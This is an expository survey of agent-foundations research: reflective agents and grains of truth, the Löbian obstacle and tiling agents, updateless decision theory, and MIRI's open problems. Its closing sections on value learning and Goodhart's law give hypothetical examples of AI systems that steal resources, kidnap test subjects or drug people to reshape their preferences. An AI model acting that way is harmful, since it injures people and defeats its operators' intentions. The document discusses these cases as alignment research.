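A grain of truth lets agents learn to predict what happens to them, but it does not ensure that they act well. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with two reflective agents that play matching pennies without knowing the game. The first agent, which wins when the coins match, repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails. The second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, although it could win them all by always playing heads. The second could also win every round by anticipating its opponent's pattern.

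Neither agent changes its strategy, because each has a prior that assigns very high probability to receiving zero reward forever after any departure from its routine. The agents never test these beliefs, so they never learn that the beliefs are false. Both act optimally given their beliefs, but they never approach a Nash equilibrium.

Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this trap, because acting on randomly drawn hypotheses makes them explore. Leike and colleagues show that if all the agents in a computable environment use Thompson sampling, the probability that each agent's strategy is within any chosen margin of a best reply tends to 1. These strategies are limit computable because a suitable oracle is limit computable.

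*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) extends and corrects this work. Leike and Taylor are among the co-authors, and they acknowledge that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. That problem concerns ordinary Bayesian players, who explore only when they expect it to benefit them.

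The theorem for known games covers infinitely repeated games in which each player knows their own payoffs and sees everyone's moves. Each player's prior covers all strategies that a program with the shared oracle can compute. If all players act optimally given their beliefs, their play eventually comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, even if they don't know that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the next round end up choosing heads about half the time.

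A more general theorem covers any computable extensive-form game, where players act over time and may have different information, even if the game does not repeat. Players who use Thompson sampling again come close to best replies with a probability that tends to 1, even if they do not know at first that other players exist. The guarantee covers only situations that arise during play, because players cannot learn how others would have responded to moves that nobody made.

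Earlier impossibility results seemed to rule out rational agents of equal power predicting each other. Dean Foster and Peyton Young pointed out that a rational player in matching pennies randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. If someone adds a small random number to each payoff, an exact tie has probability zero. The players then stop randomizing, and either they fail to predict each other or one of them misses an easy win.

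Wyeth and colleagues answer that their theory does not allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. The oracle can also create an exact tie, because the players' beliefs depend on how it assigns the probability left over from programs that never finish. Their reply removes the contradiction but also shows how much their result depends on the oracle.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and others proposed in 2023, does not take for granted, as AIXI does, that its later choices will be optimal. It predicts them from a model of its own behaviour and chooses only its next action:

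$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a}\; V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t}\,a)$$

where $\xi$ predicts percepts, $\zeta$ predicts the agent's own later actions, and $V$ is the total discounted reward the agent expects after history $h_{<t}$ and action $a$. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people plan in a similar way, since we make plans without knowing what we will eventually do.

Self-AIXI might still learn to plan far ahead. Once its self-model has learned that it picks the best next action, its estimates of later reward include one step of planning. Choosing the best action according to those estimates then amounts to planning two steps ahead, and repeating the process can add more steps.

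Catt and colleagues argue that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI. Their argument assumes that the agent's own strategy is among those in its self-model, but they did not construct a class of strategies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues construct one using a reflective oracle. The argument also assumes, roughly, that the later actions the self-model predicts are not much further from optimal after an unusual action than after a typical one. Meulemans and colleagues report that this assumption fails for Solomonoff-style priors, so the argument does not apply to those priors.

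Meulemans and colleagues, a group mostly at Google that includes Hutter, combine the two models. Their agent considers whole "universes", programs that generate both its actions and its percepts. Joint AIXI also predicts its own actions, but none of its hypotheses can carry out the maximization that selects those actions. With a suitable oracle, a hypothesis can include the agent's reasoning.

Because one program explains both the agent and its surroundings, the agent's choices are evidence about others who resemble it. A preference for simplicity makes such resemblance likely. If describing an agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two copies of it takes little more, while describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000. An agent that expects to face its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore cooperate, as evidential decision theory recommends, whereas Fallenstein and colleagues'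 causal agents defect.

An agent with the usual separation from its environment can also learn to cooperate if it considers a world in which the opponent copies its move. In one of Meulemans and colleagues' examples, two such agents give this world probability $\alpha$, and the rest of their prior covers opponents who choose independently. Let $m$ be the probability that a strategy drawn from the independent part of the prior would keep defecting forever against a defector. The agents settle on cooperating if $\alpha$ is greater than $m/(1+m)$ and on defecting if $\alpha$ is smaller. For instance, if $m$ is 1/4, the threshold is 1/5. But these agents cooperate because they falsely believe that their move causes the opponent's, whereas an embedded agent needs only to believe that the opponent resembles it.

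The main convergence theorem covers agents whose priors contain a grain of truth and meet a further technical condition. These agents approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts optimally given its beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. This is a weak guarantee, because an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can be very wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any environment, any set of deterministic strategies is an equilibrium of this kind for some set of beliefs. The theorem therefore does not ensure that similar agents cooperate.

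To provide the grain of truth, they adapt reflective oracles and introduce an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about one particular mixture of hypotheses, which can themselves consult the same oracle. They prove that the inductor exists and that its predictions converge on the truth in every universe in its class, which includes all the computable ones.

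Unlike a reflective oracle, this oracle does not reassign the probability of programs that stop printing. The agent can interpret this missing probability as the chance that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. However, all agents that use the oracle must have the same prior. They can also consult it only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

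### What unlimited computing power leaves out

Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their idealized agents could set "a gold standard for embedded multi-agent learning". They have a good case when it comes to mutual prediction, because an agent no longer has to be more powerful than everything it reasons about, and two equally powerful agents can have accurate beliefs about each other.

But an embedded agent is also smaller than its world, whereas these agents have unlimited computing power. The size argument showed that a machine cannot run all its hypotheses if one of them describes a world that contains the machine. A reflective agent avoids this problem by querying an oracle, which uses none of the agent's computing power. A real machine would have to approximate the oracle's answer, and limit computability puts no bound on how long a good approximation takes. The agents are also logically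 omniscient about ordinary programs that finish, since they can use the oracle to find out what any such program returns.

Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that real agents have limited computing power. They defend the idealization as a way to distinguish the difficulties caused by that limit from those caused by the lack of a clean separation between agent and environment. The defence is reasonable, and their results show that the paradoxes of mutual prediction do not make perfect Bayesian reasoning impossible. But the results do not cover every problem that the lack of separation causes. In the Heating Up game, an agent's reward depends on the physical effects of its thinking, and there are no such effects when an agent deliberates only by asking an oracle one question that uses no resources.

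The assumption that all players consult the same oracle is also hard to defend. Wyeth and colleagues do not see how to justify it for people in general, though they think it makes sense for an agent that models itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture. Two AI systems built by different companies would have no obvious reason to share an oracle. If they approximated different ones, one system might keep left on the narrow road while the other kept right.

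## Trusting one's future self and successors

An embedded agent also has to predict itself. A plan that takes a year depends on thousands of later decisions, made by a physical system that may by then have learned a great deal, suffered damage or rewritten its own code. AIXI plans as if these decisions will be optimal, but nothing guarantees this once the environment runs the agent's code, as it does in Orseau and Ring's framework. The agent's future self is part of the world, so the agent needs a reason to expect that self to behave well.

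Demski and Garrabrant conclude that for an embedded agent there is no deep difference between building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals the same over time. Leaving its own code unchanged is one way of choosing a successor. The same theory should therefore cover an agent that edits its program, one that builds a second machine, and one that only keeps learning.

A successor is most useful if it can do things that its predecessor cannot, but then the predecessor can't check it by predicting what it will do. Someone who could foresee every move of a strong chess program would play as well as the program. An agent therefore has to reason about smarter successors in abstract terms. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, calls this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vingean reflection is justified trust in such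 a successor. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people rely on something similar when they plan a driving route to a new city without planning the steps they will take on foot.

Standard decision theory doesn't model this kind of trust. A Bayesian agent is logically omniscient, so if it knows that its future self will choose rationally, it also knows exactly what that self will choose in every situation. Updateless decision theory makes the present agent's task even larger, because the agent has to choose its response to every possible observation in advance. With 20 possible observations and three actions for each, the less capable present agent has to find the best of about 3.5 billion plans, while its future self only has to pick one of three actions after making an observation.

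### An agent that demands a proof

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent simple enough for exact results. The agent makes one observation $o$ and takes one action $a$. The action includes any changes the agent makes to its own internal state, so the formalism treats rewriting its code like moving an arm. The agent has a definition of the action's expected utility, $EU(o,a)$, in the language of set theory, but it never has to calculate the values of this function.

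The agent starts with a fallback policy $\pi_{fb}$, which gives a default action for every observation and may simply be "do nothing". A second component, the suggester, is a clever program that nobody fully trusts. It can propose a different action $a$, but it has to supply a formal proof that

$$EU(o,a) \ge EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o))$$

The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default. The proofs use a fixed theory $T$, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. As long as the theorems of $T$ are true, this suggester-verifier agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, even if the suggester is malicious.

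Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has almost the same design. It is a program that searches for a proof that a change to its own code would be an improvement, and makes the change when it finds one. In Fallenstein and Soares's terms, it is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain one.

### The attempted proof

Suppose the agent is considering an action $a$ that replaces it with a successor of the same design. The successor has its own theory $T'$, its own suggester and its own fallback policy $\pi'_{fb}$, and $\pi'$ is the policy it will actually follow. It will make the observation $o'$ with probability $P'(o')$. With probability $P'(*)$, the boundary between agent and environment breaks down before then, perhaps because something damages the machine, and the expected utility is $EU'_*$. The value of the replacement is therefore

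$$EU(o,a) = P'(*)\,EU'_* + \sum_{o'} P'(o')\,EU'(o',\pi'(o'))$$

Fallenstein and Soares assume that $T$ proves this equation. They also assume that $T$ proves the replacement would be good enough if the successor only ever followed its fallback:

$$P'(*)\,EU'_* + \sum_{o'} P'(o')\,EU'(o',\pi'_{fb}(o')) \ge EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o))$$

For example, the old fallback might be worth 0.5. The new machine has a 10% chance of breaking down, which would leave a value of 0.2, and its fallback is worth 0.6 whatever it observes. The total is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56, so the replacement is an improvement as long as the successor never does worse than its own fallback. The agent can try to prove this with the argument that convinced its designers:

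1. The successor's source code shows that after any observation it either takes its fallback action or has a proof in $T'$ that its action is at least as good.
2. If it takes the fallback action, it does exactly as well as the fallback.
3. If it has a proof in $T'$ that its action is at least as good, then the action is at least as good, because whatever $T'$ proves is true.
4. So the successor never does worse than its fallback, and the agent may adopt it.

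Everything here is routine except the last clause of step 3. To use it, the agent needs a trust principle, which says that for every predicate $\varphi$

$$T \vdash \forall n:\ \Box_{T'}\varphi(n) \to \varphi(n)$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves" and $\Box_{T'}$ means "$T'$ proves that". The agent could check any particular proof if it saw one. But the successor will find its proofs later, in response to observations that nobody has made yet, so the agent needs a general rule. Without one, it can't exclude a successor that "proves" a disastrous action to be a good one, and the replacement in the example might be worth as little as 0.02.

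*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) also finds that permission to delegate is harder to justify than accepting another agent's judgement about one action. It suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The restriction makes the logical problem easier, but the first agent then has to approve every action, which loses much of the benefit of having a successor.

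### Why a theory cannot endorse itself

The obvious choice is to let the successor keep the same theory, so that $T' = T$. Gödel's technique for self-reference lets us write a theory $T$ that contains ZFC and the trust principle for itself. If $\varphi$ is the statement $0 = 1$, the principle is that if $T$ proves $0 = 1$, then $0 = 1$. Since 0 is not 1, this means that $T$ does not prove a contradiction.

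By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. This follows from Löb's theorem that such a theory proves "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$" only if it proves $P$. A consistent theory does not prove $0 = 1$, so it cannot prove that $0 = 1$ has no proof. A theory that contains the trust principle for itself is therefore inconsistent and proves every statement.

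If we add the principle only for the statement that the agent needs, that action $a'$ is at least as good as the successor's fallback after observation $o'$, then by Löb's theorem the theory proves this statement for every action and every observation. The agent will therefore accept any suggestion.

If both agents use ZFC, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent, the trust principle is not available and step 3 fails. The agent can't use this argument to approve even a copy of itself on a faster chip. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 draft.

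Gödel machines face the same obstacle and a second, stranger one. A Gödel machine changes its code only if it can prove that the change is strictly better than carrying on as it is. But it can't prove that its own theory is consistent. For all it can prove, a future version might find a contradiction and use it to "prove" that it should adopt any policy, including the best possible one. Since the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any change is strictly better than carrying on.

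### The button that is never pressed

The trust principle also fails in a way that doesn't depend on Gödel's coding of sentences. Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button but doesn't care when. On each turn, it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in the same situation on the next turn with the same code. It reasons, "If I wait, then on the next turn I will either press the button or have found a sound argument that it will get pressed even if I wait again. Either way, the button gets pressed, so I may as well wait." The agent waits, repeats the argument on the next turn, and never presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox, the subject of a 2013 report by Yudkowsky.

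In the suggester-verifier formalism, pressing is worth 1 and is the fallback action. Waiting is worth whatever the agent's action on the next turn is worth. If the agent presses on the next turn, waiting now is worth 1. If it waits again, it will have a proof that waiting is worth at least 1, and by the trust principle that proof is right. So the agent can prove that waiting is as good as pressing, although an agent that always waits gets nothing. The equation for the value of waiting doesn't reveal the mistake, because if the agent is going to wait on the next turn, the equation only sets the value of waiting equal to itself.

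An agent that uses ZFC can't complete this argument, because ZFC does not contain the trust principle. The agent finds no acceptable proof for waiting, so it takes its fallback action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". Any solution to the obstacle has to let an agent approve good successors without letting it approve endless delay. In Demski and Garrabrant's summary, agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust them for no reason tend to be consistent but procrastinate forever.

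### Sequences of theories

One repair gives each successor a weaker theory than its predecessor's. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the axiom that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same axiom about $T_1$, and so on. No theory in the sequence has such an axiom about itself. All of them are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an extremely large infinite number whose existence ZFC can't prove.

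An agent that uses $T_7$ can complete step 3 for a successor that uses $T_6$. That successor can adopt one that uses $T_5$, and so on, but after seven rewrites the agent is left with $T_0$ and can't justify another rewrite. Starting at $T_{1000}$ only postpones the problem, and an agent that often makes small improvements would use up its levels on trivial changes. MIRI researchers built a prototype of this kind of reasoning in a theorem prover, a program that helps people write and check formal proofs. According to a reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *consolidated public reviews*, the prototype can reason about programs that check proofs about programs that check proofs, to a depth that depends on how large an inaccessible cardinal one assumes.

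In 2013, Fallenstein found a more promising sequence, made up of infinitely many sound theories, meaning theories that prove only true statements. Each $T_n$ endorses the next, $T_{n+1}$, so an agent can justify an unlimited series of rewrites. The endorsement covers only statements of the form "for every $\ell$, $\psi(k,\ell)$", where a program can decide whether $\psi(k,\ell)$ is true for any particular $k$ and $\ell$. One such statement is that for every time $\ell$, the AI has not destroyed the world by time $\ell$. If a statement of this form is false, a finite calculation can show it.

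"Somebody eventually presses the button" is not a statement of this kind, because however long the button has gone unpressed, somebody may still press it. The sequence therefore gives an agent no general permission to trust its successor's proofs that the button will get pressed, so the argument for waiting fails.

A comparison of total utilities seems to have the wrong form too, since it involves two infinite sums. Fallenstein and Soares get around this by giving each turn $t$ a weight $\gamma_t$, with weights that add up to a finite total, and a utility between 0 and 1. The agent then has to prove that for all $N$ and $N'$

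$$\sum_{t=0}^{N}\gamma_t\,EU(o,a,t) + \sum_{t=N+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t \;\ge\; \sum_{t=0}^{N'}\gamma_t\,EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o),t)$$

The second sum is the most that the new plan could still earn after turn $N$. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the new plan can earn at most 1/8 after its first three turns. Suppose it has earned 0.6 by then, and the fallback plan has earned 0.7. The new plan could still reach 0.725, so it may still be as good. If it has earned 0.62 after four turns, it can reach only 0.6825, which is less than 0.7, so the comparison has failed. If the weights and utilities are computable, a computer can always detect that a worse plan is worse after finitely many turns.

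The 2013 draft of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* introduced the name "tiling" for agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. It gives two ways to construct infinite sequences of agents in which, according to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start. According to the draft's abstract, quoted in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, these methods show how to avoid the obstacle but only partially address "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence".

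Implementing such a scheme has proved laborious. Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, interviewed Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind who had tried with his team to implement one called model polymorphism, in which the agent proves that an action is safe for some unspecified number of further steps. The team worked in Botworld, a simulated world simple enough to check every detail. They built much of the necessary infrastructure, but proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection turned out to be a massive undertaking.

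Other researchers have kept a single theory and changed how the agent uses it. In *a simple model of the loebstacle*, a sequence of agents that all use Peano arithmetic can continue, quit or explode. Each agent searches for proofs about particular options, in descending order of utility. Self-trust can fail because of which option the next agent considers first. The agent in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) accepts successors it can prove safe. At first it fails to prove that it is safe itself, but it succeeds after a small change to its rule.

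### Would a real system wait for a proof?

The obstacle may come from modelling an AI as acting only on formal proofs, rather than from self-improvement itself. People trust their own future judgement without proving anything about it. MIRI conceded in 2015 that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

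Fallenstein and Soares give two reasons for studying proof-based agents anyway. The first is that formal logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, though a poor one for reasoning about the physical world. They expect a self-improving AI to use it whenever it needs to be extremely confident that a new version of its program has some property. This is plausible for narrow properties, such as a faster proof checker accepting exactly the same proofs as the old one. It is much less plausible for the property in their model, that the successor's actions have at least as much expected utility as the fallback. If the successor is a large neural network, nobody knows how to state this property as a theorem about its weights, let alone prove it.

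Their second reason is that similar problems are likely to appear in systems that don't use proofs. Good evidence supports this, at least for all-or-nothing beliefs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. Logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true and that the agent knows this, which is the trust principle in another form. Logics of belief assume that the agent never believes a contradiction and believes that it never does. If the agent can also form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem makes these logics inconsistent. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

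Reasoning with probabilities helps more. In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. If its probability for a sentence lies strictly between two fractions, the system is certain that it does, but it is never certain of the exact value. This small uncertainty is enough to avoid a contradiction. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in the same year that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Later, logical inductors also trusted their future probabilities without becoming inconsistent. Kumar suggested in his interview with Creighton that logical inductors might solve the problem of self-reference.

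But Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the system of Christiano and his co-authors is subject to almost the same form of the procrastination paradox as proof-based systems. So the second reason seems right about procrastination, which requires only that an agent trust its successor to do the work without asking when. The Löbian obstacle depends more on the demand for certainty, and an agent with graded beliefs may not face it.

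### Tiling without proofs

Until recently, the positive results on Vingean reflection covered only limited decision procedures, such as satisficers, which accept any option that is good enough. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches theorems for agents that maximize expected utility. A reply under *seeking collaborators*, Demski's description of the project, explains the move away from the Löbian approach. Its writer has lost interest in that approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look "much less suspicious".

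*Understanding Trust* defines one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them trusts its later selves in this sense. The definition also applies to two different agents, so it can be used to ask when people should trust an AI, or whether an AI is content to let people make their own decisions about it.

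Many agents don't tile. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for \$10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth \$45 on average. After heads, paying only loses the agent \$10, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. An agent that follows either theory therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss so that it will pay. An updateless agent pays without rewriting itself.

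UDT 1.1, the later of Wei Dai's two versions of updateless decision theory, chooses a complete policy at once, and its tiling theorem is almost trivial. Demski and colleagues assume that the environment is fair, meaning that only the agent's outward behaviour affects its utility. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that behaves identically without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent has already chosen all its future actions, so the theorem does not describe trust in a future self whose actions the agent can't predict.

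UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time and stays uncertain about the others, which is closer to Vingean reflection but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice in between. Two greens pay \$10, two reds pay \$5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks the probability that its other choice is green is below one third, it will choose red. Such an agent would have a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1, so the theorem requires the assumption that such problems don't arise.

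With this and some further assumptions, Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action $a_m$:

$$E_p(u \mid \pi^*(o)=a_m) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A_{-m}} E_p(u \mid \pi^*(o)=a)$$

Here $u$ is utility, $p$ the agent's prior, $\pi^*$ its policy, and $A_{-m}$ the set of actions that don't modify the agent. A robot might be able to modify itself, for example, by soldering its circuits in the morning so that it is certain to turn left in the evening.

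1. Because the environment is fair, soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder and then turning left anyway.
2. Turning left is worth no more than the best evening action combined with the best morning action.
3. The robot expects an evening self that picks the action with the highest expected utility to do at least as well as this best combination.
4. The robot knows that its evening self does choose this way, so some morning action that leaves its circuits alone is at least as good as soldering.

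The robot doesn't know which way it will turn, so the result respects the Vingean principle to some extent. Demski and colleagues admit that step 3 comes close to violating it, because the robot must know, or overestimate, how much its future choice will be worth. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

The theorem also leaves out some of the main reasons for self-improvement. A self-modification in this formalism fixes the agent's action in one future situation. It can't make the agent run faster or cooler, and fairness rules out environments in which speed or temperature would matter, such as the Heating Up game. So the theorem gives conditions under which an agent has no reason to override its later choices, but it does not show that an agent's goals survive as it becomes more capable.

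A realistic version would also have to apply to an agent that can't work out all the consequences of its beliefs. Demski and colleagues would like to start from logical induction, but a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, and an updateless agent that relied on them would be committed to arbitrary plans. They want the agent to use its later calculations the way it would use evidence in a variant of the coin problem, where the coin is biased and the agent first sees some trial tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the trial tosses that might have occurred, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay. Updateless decision theory uses evidence when that is advantageous, but nobody has yet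 shown how to make it treat the results of calculations in the same way. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier produced a version for logical inductors, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

Work on these gaps continued after the paper. In notes posted as abramdemski (2025), Demski describes an attempt to improve the theorems by letting different instances of an updateless agent communicate. The idea excited Garrabrant, but Demski's first proof sketch was wrong, and he discarded several later drafts.

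An unsigned manuscript that was online by June 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to weaken the assumption behind step 3. It lets the agent misjudge the value of its future choice by some amount $\varepsilon$, and argues that modifying itself can then look better by at most $\varepsilon$. If the agent faces the same kind of decision repeatedly and learns as Oesterheld's theory of bounded rationality requires, the average error is supposed to shrink to zero. Nobody appears to have reviewed the proofs. One version assumes, among other things, that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another. The other drops this assumption but requires the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions forever, though less and less often. Some of those combinations may be too dangerous to try even once.

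## How the formalization problems fit among MIRI's other open questions

Trust in successors is one of MIRI's open problems. MIRI's researchers have published two classifications of these problems, and both include the two that Soares formalized, learning and acting inside the world.

### Two maps

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, grouped questions by what the builders of a smarter-than-human AI would have to achieve. Questions about highly reliable agent designs concern how to make the AI reliably pursue whatever goals it has. Those about value specification concern how to specify good goals, and those about error tolerance concern how to make the AI let its programmers correct their mistakes.

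Within these groups, MIRI kept only problems that people could work on immediately, that few others were studying, that mattered particularly for aligned systems, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI. Program verification, which proves that code does what its specification requires, is crucial for reliable software, but MIRI left it out because many researchers were already working on it. The agenda is therefore not a full list of what a safe AI needs.

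The first version of the agenda was titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* and called its third group "The Value Learning Problem". MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, four of them on reliable design. In 2016, MIRI changed the agenda's title to distinguish it from a new agenda about machine learning. MIRI's researchers planned to divide their time about equally between the two agendas, according to its *New paper* (2016).

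The second division of the open questions, by Demski and Garrabrant (2018), starts from Emmy, the embedded agent, instead of her builders. Decision theory is about how she chooses, and embedded world-models are about how she represents a world larger than herself. Robust delegation is about how she can build, or become, something smarter that still pursues her goals. Subsystem alignment is about keeping her parts from working against her.

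| Problem | Technical agenda | Four-part division | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalized induction | Reliable design (world-models) | World-models | Logical uncertainty |
| Naturalized interaction | Reliable design (world-models) | No single place | Counterfactuals, ontology identification |
| Ontology identification | Reliable design (world-models) | World-models | Multi-level models |
| Logical counterfactuals | Reliable design (decision theory) | Decision theory | Logical uncertainty |
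| Copies and predictors | Reliable design (decision theory) | Decision theory | Logical counterfactuals |
| Updateless choice | Reliable design (decision theory) | Decision theory | World-models, logical uncertainty |
| Logical uncertainty | Reliable design (own heading) | World-models | None listed |
| Grain of truth | No entry | World-models | None listed |
| Multi-level models | Value specification | World-models | None listed |
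| Vingean reflection, Löbian obstacle | Reliable design (own heading) | Delegation | Logic and probability |
| Value learning | Value specification | Delegation | Ontology identification, multi-level models |
| Goodhart's law | No entry | Delegation | Counterfactuals, realizability |
| Corrigibility | Error tolerance | Delegation | None listed |
| Low impact | Error tolerance | No entry | A boundary around the agent |
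| Subsystem alignment | No entry | Subsystem alignment | Goodhart's law |

The largest change is in robust delegation, which combines problems from all three older groups because it treats an agent's later self and a separate successor alike. An agent that keeps its goals while it learns then faces much the same problem as a person who wants an AI to adopt human goals. Taylor et al. (2016) had already called the line between two of the older groups, value specification and error tolerance, blurry because protection from programmers' mistakes is itself something people value.

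### Which links are proved

The last column of the table mixes theorems with judgements. Soares and Fallenstein write that a theory of logical uncertainty "seems necessary" to formalize naturalized induction. The size argument proves that an embedded agent cannot learn about its world by running every hypothesis, but it does not prove that assigning probabilities to logical statements is the right replacement. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian hypotheses are another candidate for that replacement. Logical uncertainty is also not sufficient, because logical induction left Soares's other questions open.

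Scoring depends on ontology identification by definition, because a score for diamonds needs a rule that finds them in the world-model. It depends less on counterfactuals. Orseau and Ring score a starting program by what follows from it, without asking what the running program could have done instead. Counterfactuals become necessary when judging a single choice, or when an agent has to make one.

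Soares and Fallenstein also expect counterfactuals to depend on logical uncertainty. An agent has to consider that a known program might do something it does not do, and a reasoner who is unsure of the program's output can at least consider both possibilities. This is again a judgement about what would help, and logical uncertainty may not be enough, since a logical inductor has it and may still never learn to take the ten-dollar bill.

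The links involving self-trust are the best supported. The Löbian obstacle is a theorem, and so is Fallenstein's result about procrastination in a probabilistic system. The claim that an AI would use something like formal proof for dangerous changes to itself is still a judgement. Soares and Fallenstein concede in a footnote that an agent with perfect reasoning under logical uncertainty would also reason well about successors. They keep the problem separate because human designers make mistakes, and a mistake here would be serious.

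### Keeping a secret from Bob

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate updateless decision theory with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability $p$ that the card is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses $p^2$ dollars if it is low and $(1-p)^2$ dollars if it is high, so he does best by stating his honest estimate.

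Suppose Alice will play only once and has drawn a low card. If she shows it, Bob states 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. But Bob is in the next room and reasons well about her. If she is someone who shows low cards, then a card she hides must be high, and he will state 1. Before the draw, her expected losses are

$$\text{show low, hide high:}\quad \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 0.50$$

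$$\text{always hide:}\quad \tfrac12 \cdot 0.25 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.25 = 0.25$$

Always hiding costs her 25 cents when the card is low and saves her 75 cents when it is high. An agent that decides after looking at a low card will show it, so Bob can always infer her card from what she does. Updateless decision theory recommends whatever her earlier self would have committed to, so she hides the card. This requires her to consider what would have happened if she had seen a different card, which Demski and Garrabrant call an observation counterfactual. They consider the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging, the coin problem in which the agent pays \$10 after heads.

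The theory requires the earlier self to foresee every situation. Alice can do this with two cards, but an agent much smaller than its world will meet possibilities it never thought of, which its original plan does not cover. The best-behaved decision theory on the list therefore depends on a kind of world-model that an embedded agent cannot have.

### Learning values and Goodhart's law

Value learning is the problem of getting an AI to acquire its operators' goals when nobody can write them down completely. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system built to cure cancer that steals resources and kidnaps test subjects. Its operators wanted a cure without causing harm along the way, and a clever system could work that out. But it could understand their intention without sharing it, just as people know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction and still use contraceptives.

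A system might learn values from labelled examples. If the examples label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, the simplest rule that fits may be that happy-looking, human-shaped things are good, and the system could then build smiling animatronic figures. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want the system to identify questions it can't settle from its data and ask about them. It should also recognize that people care more about whether the figures are human than about whether there is a breeze.

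The system needs a model of its operators to know what matters to them. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from behaviour by assuming that the person is maximizing some reward. Soares and Fallenstein consider it a good start, but they want a model that can become arbitrarily accurate and that represents the operator as part of the larger world. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty by comparing the AI to an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may want things that make no sense, and the adult could make the toddler appear to want almost anything by choosing the questions carefully.

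Even an AI that correctly locates value in human preferences might change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. For example, it could give everyone a drug that makes them want nothing but the drug. An evaluator built into the agent does not prevent this if it only measures how well people are getting what they want at the time.

Goodhart's law describes the more general danger. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. Following work by David Manheim and Garrabrant, Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms:

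- Regressional: the proxy is an imperfect measure, so the best-scoring option is usually worse than its score suggests. A coach who picks basketball players by height will get a team that is good on average, but less good than its height implies.
- Causal: the proxy accompanies the goal without producing it. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
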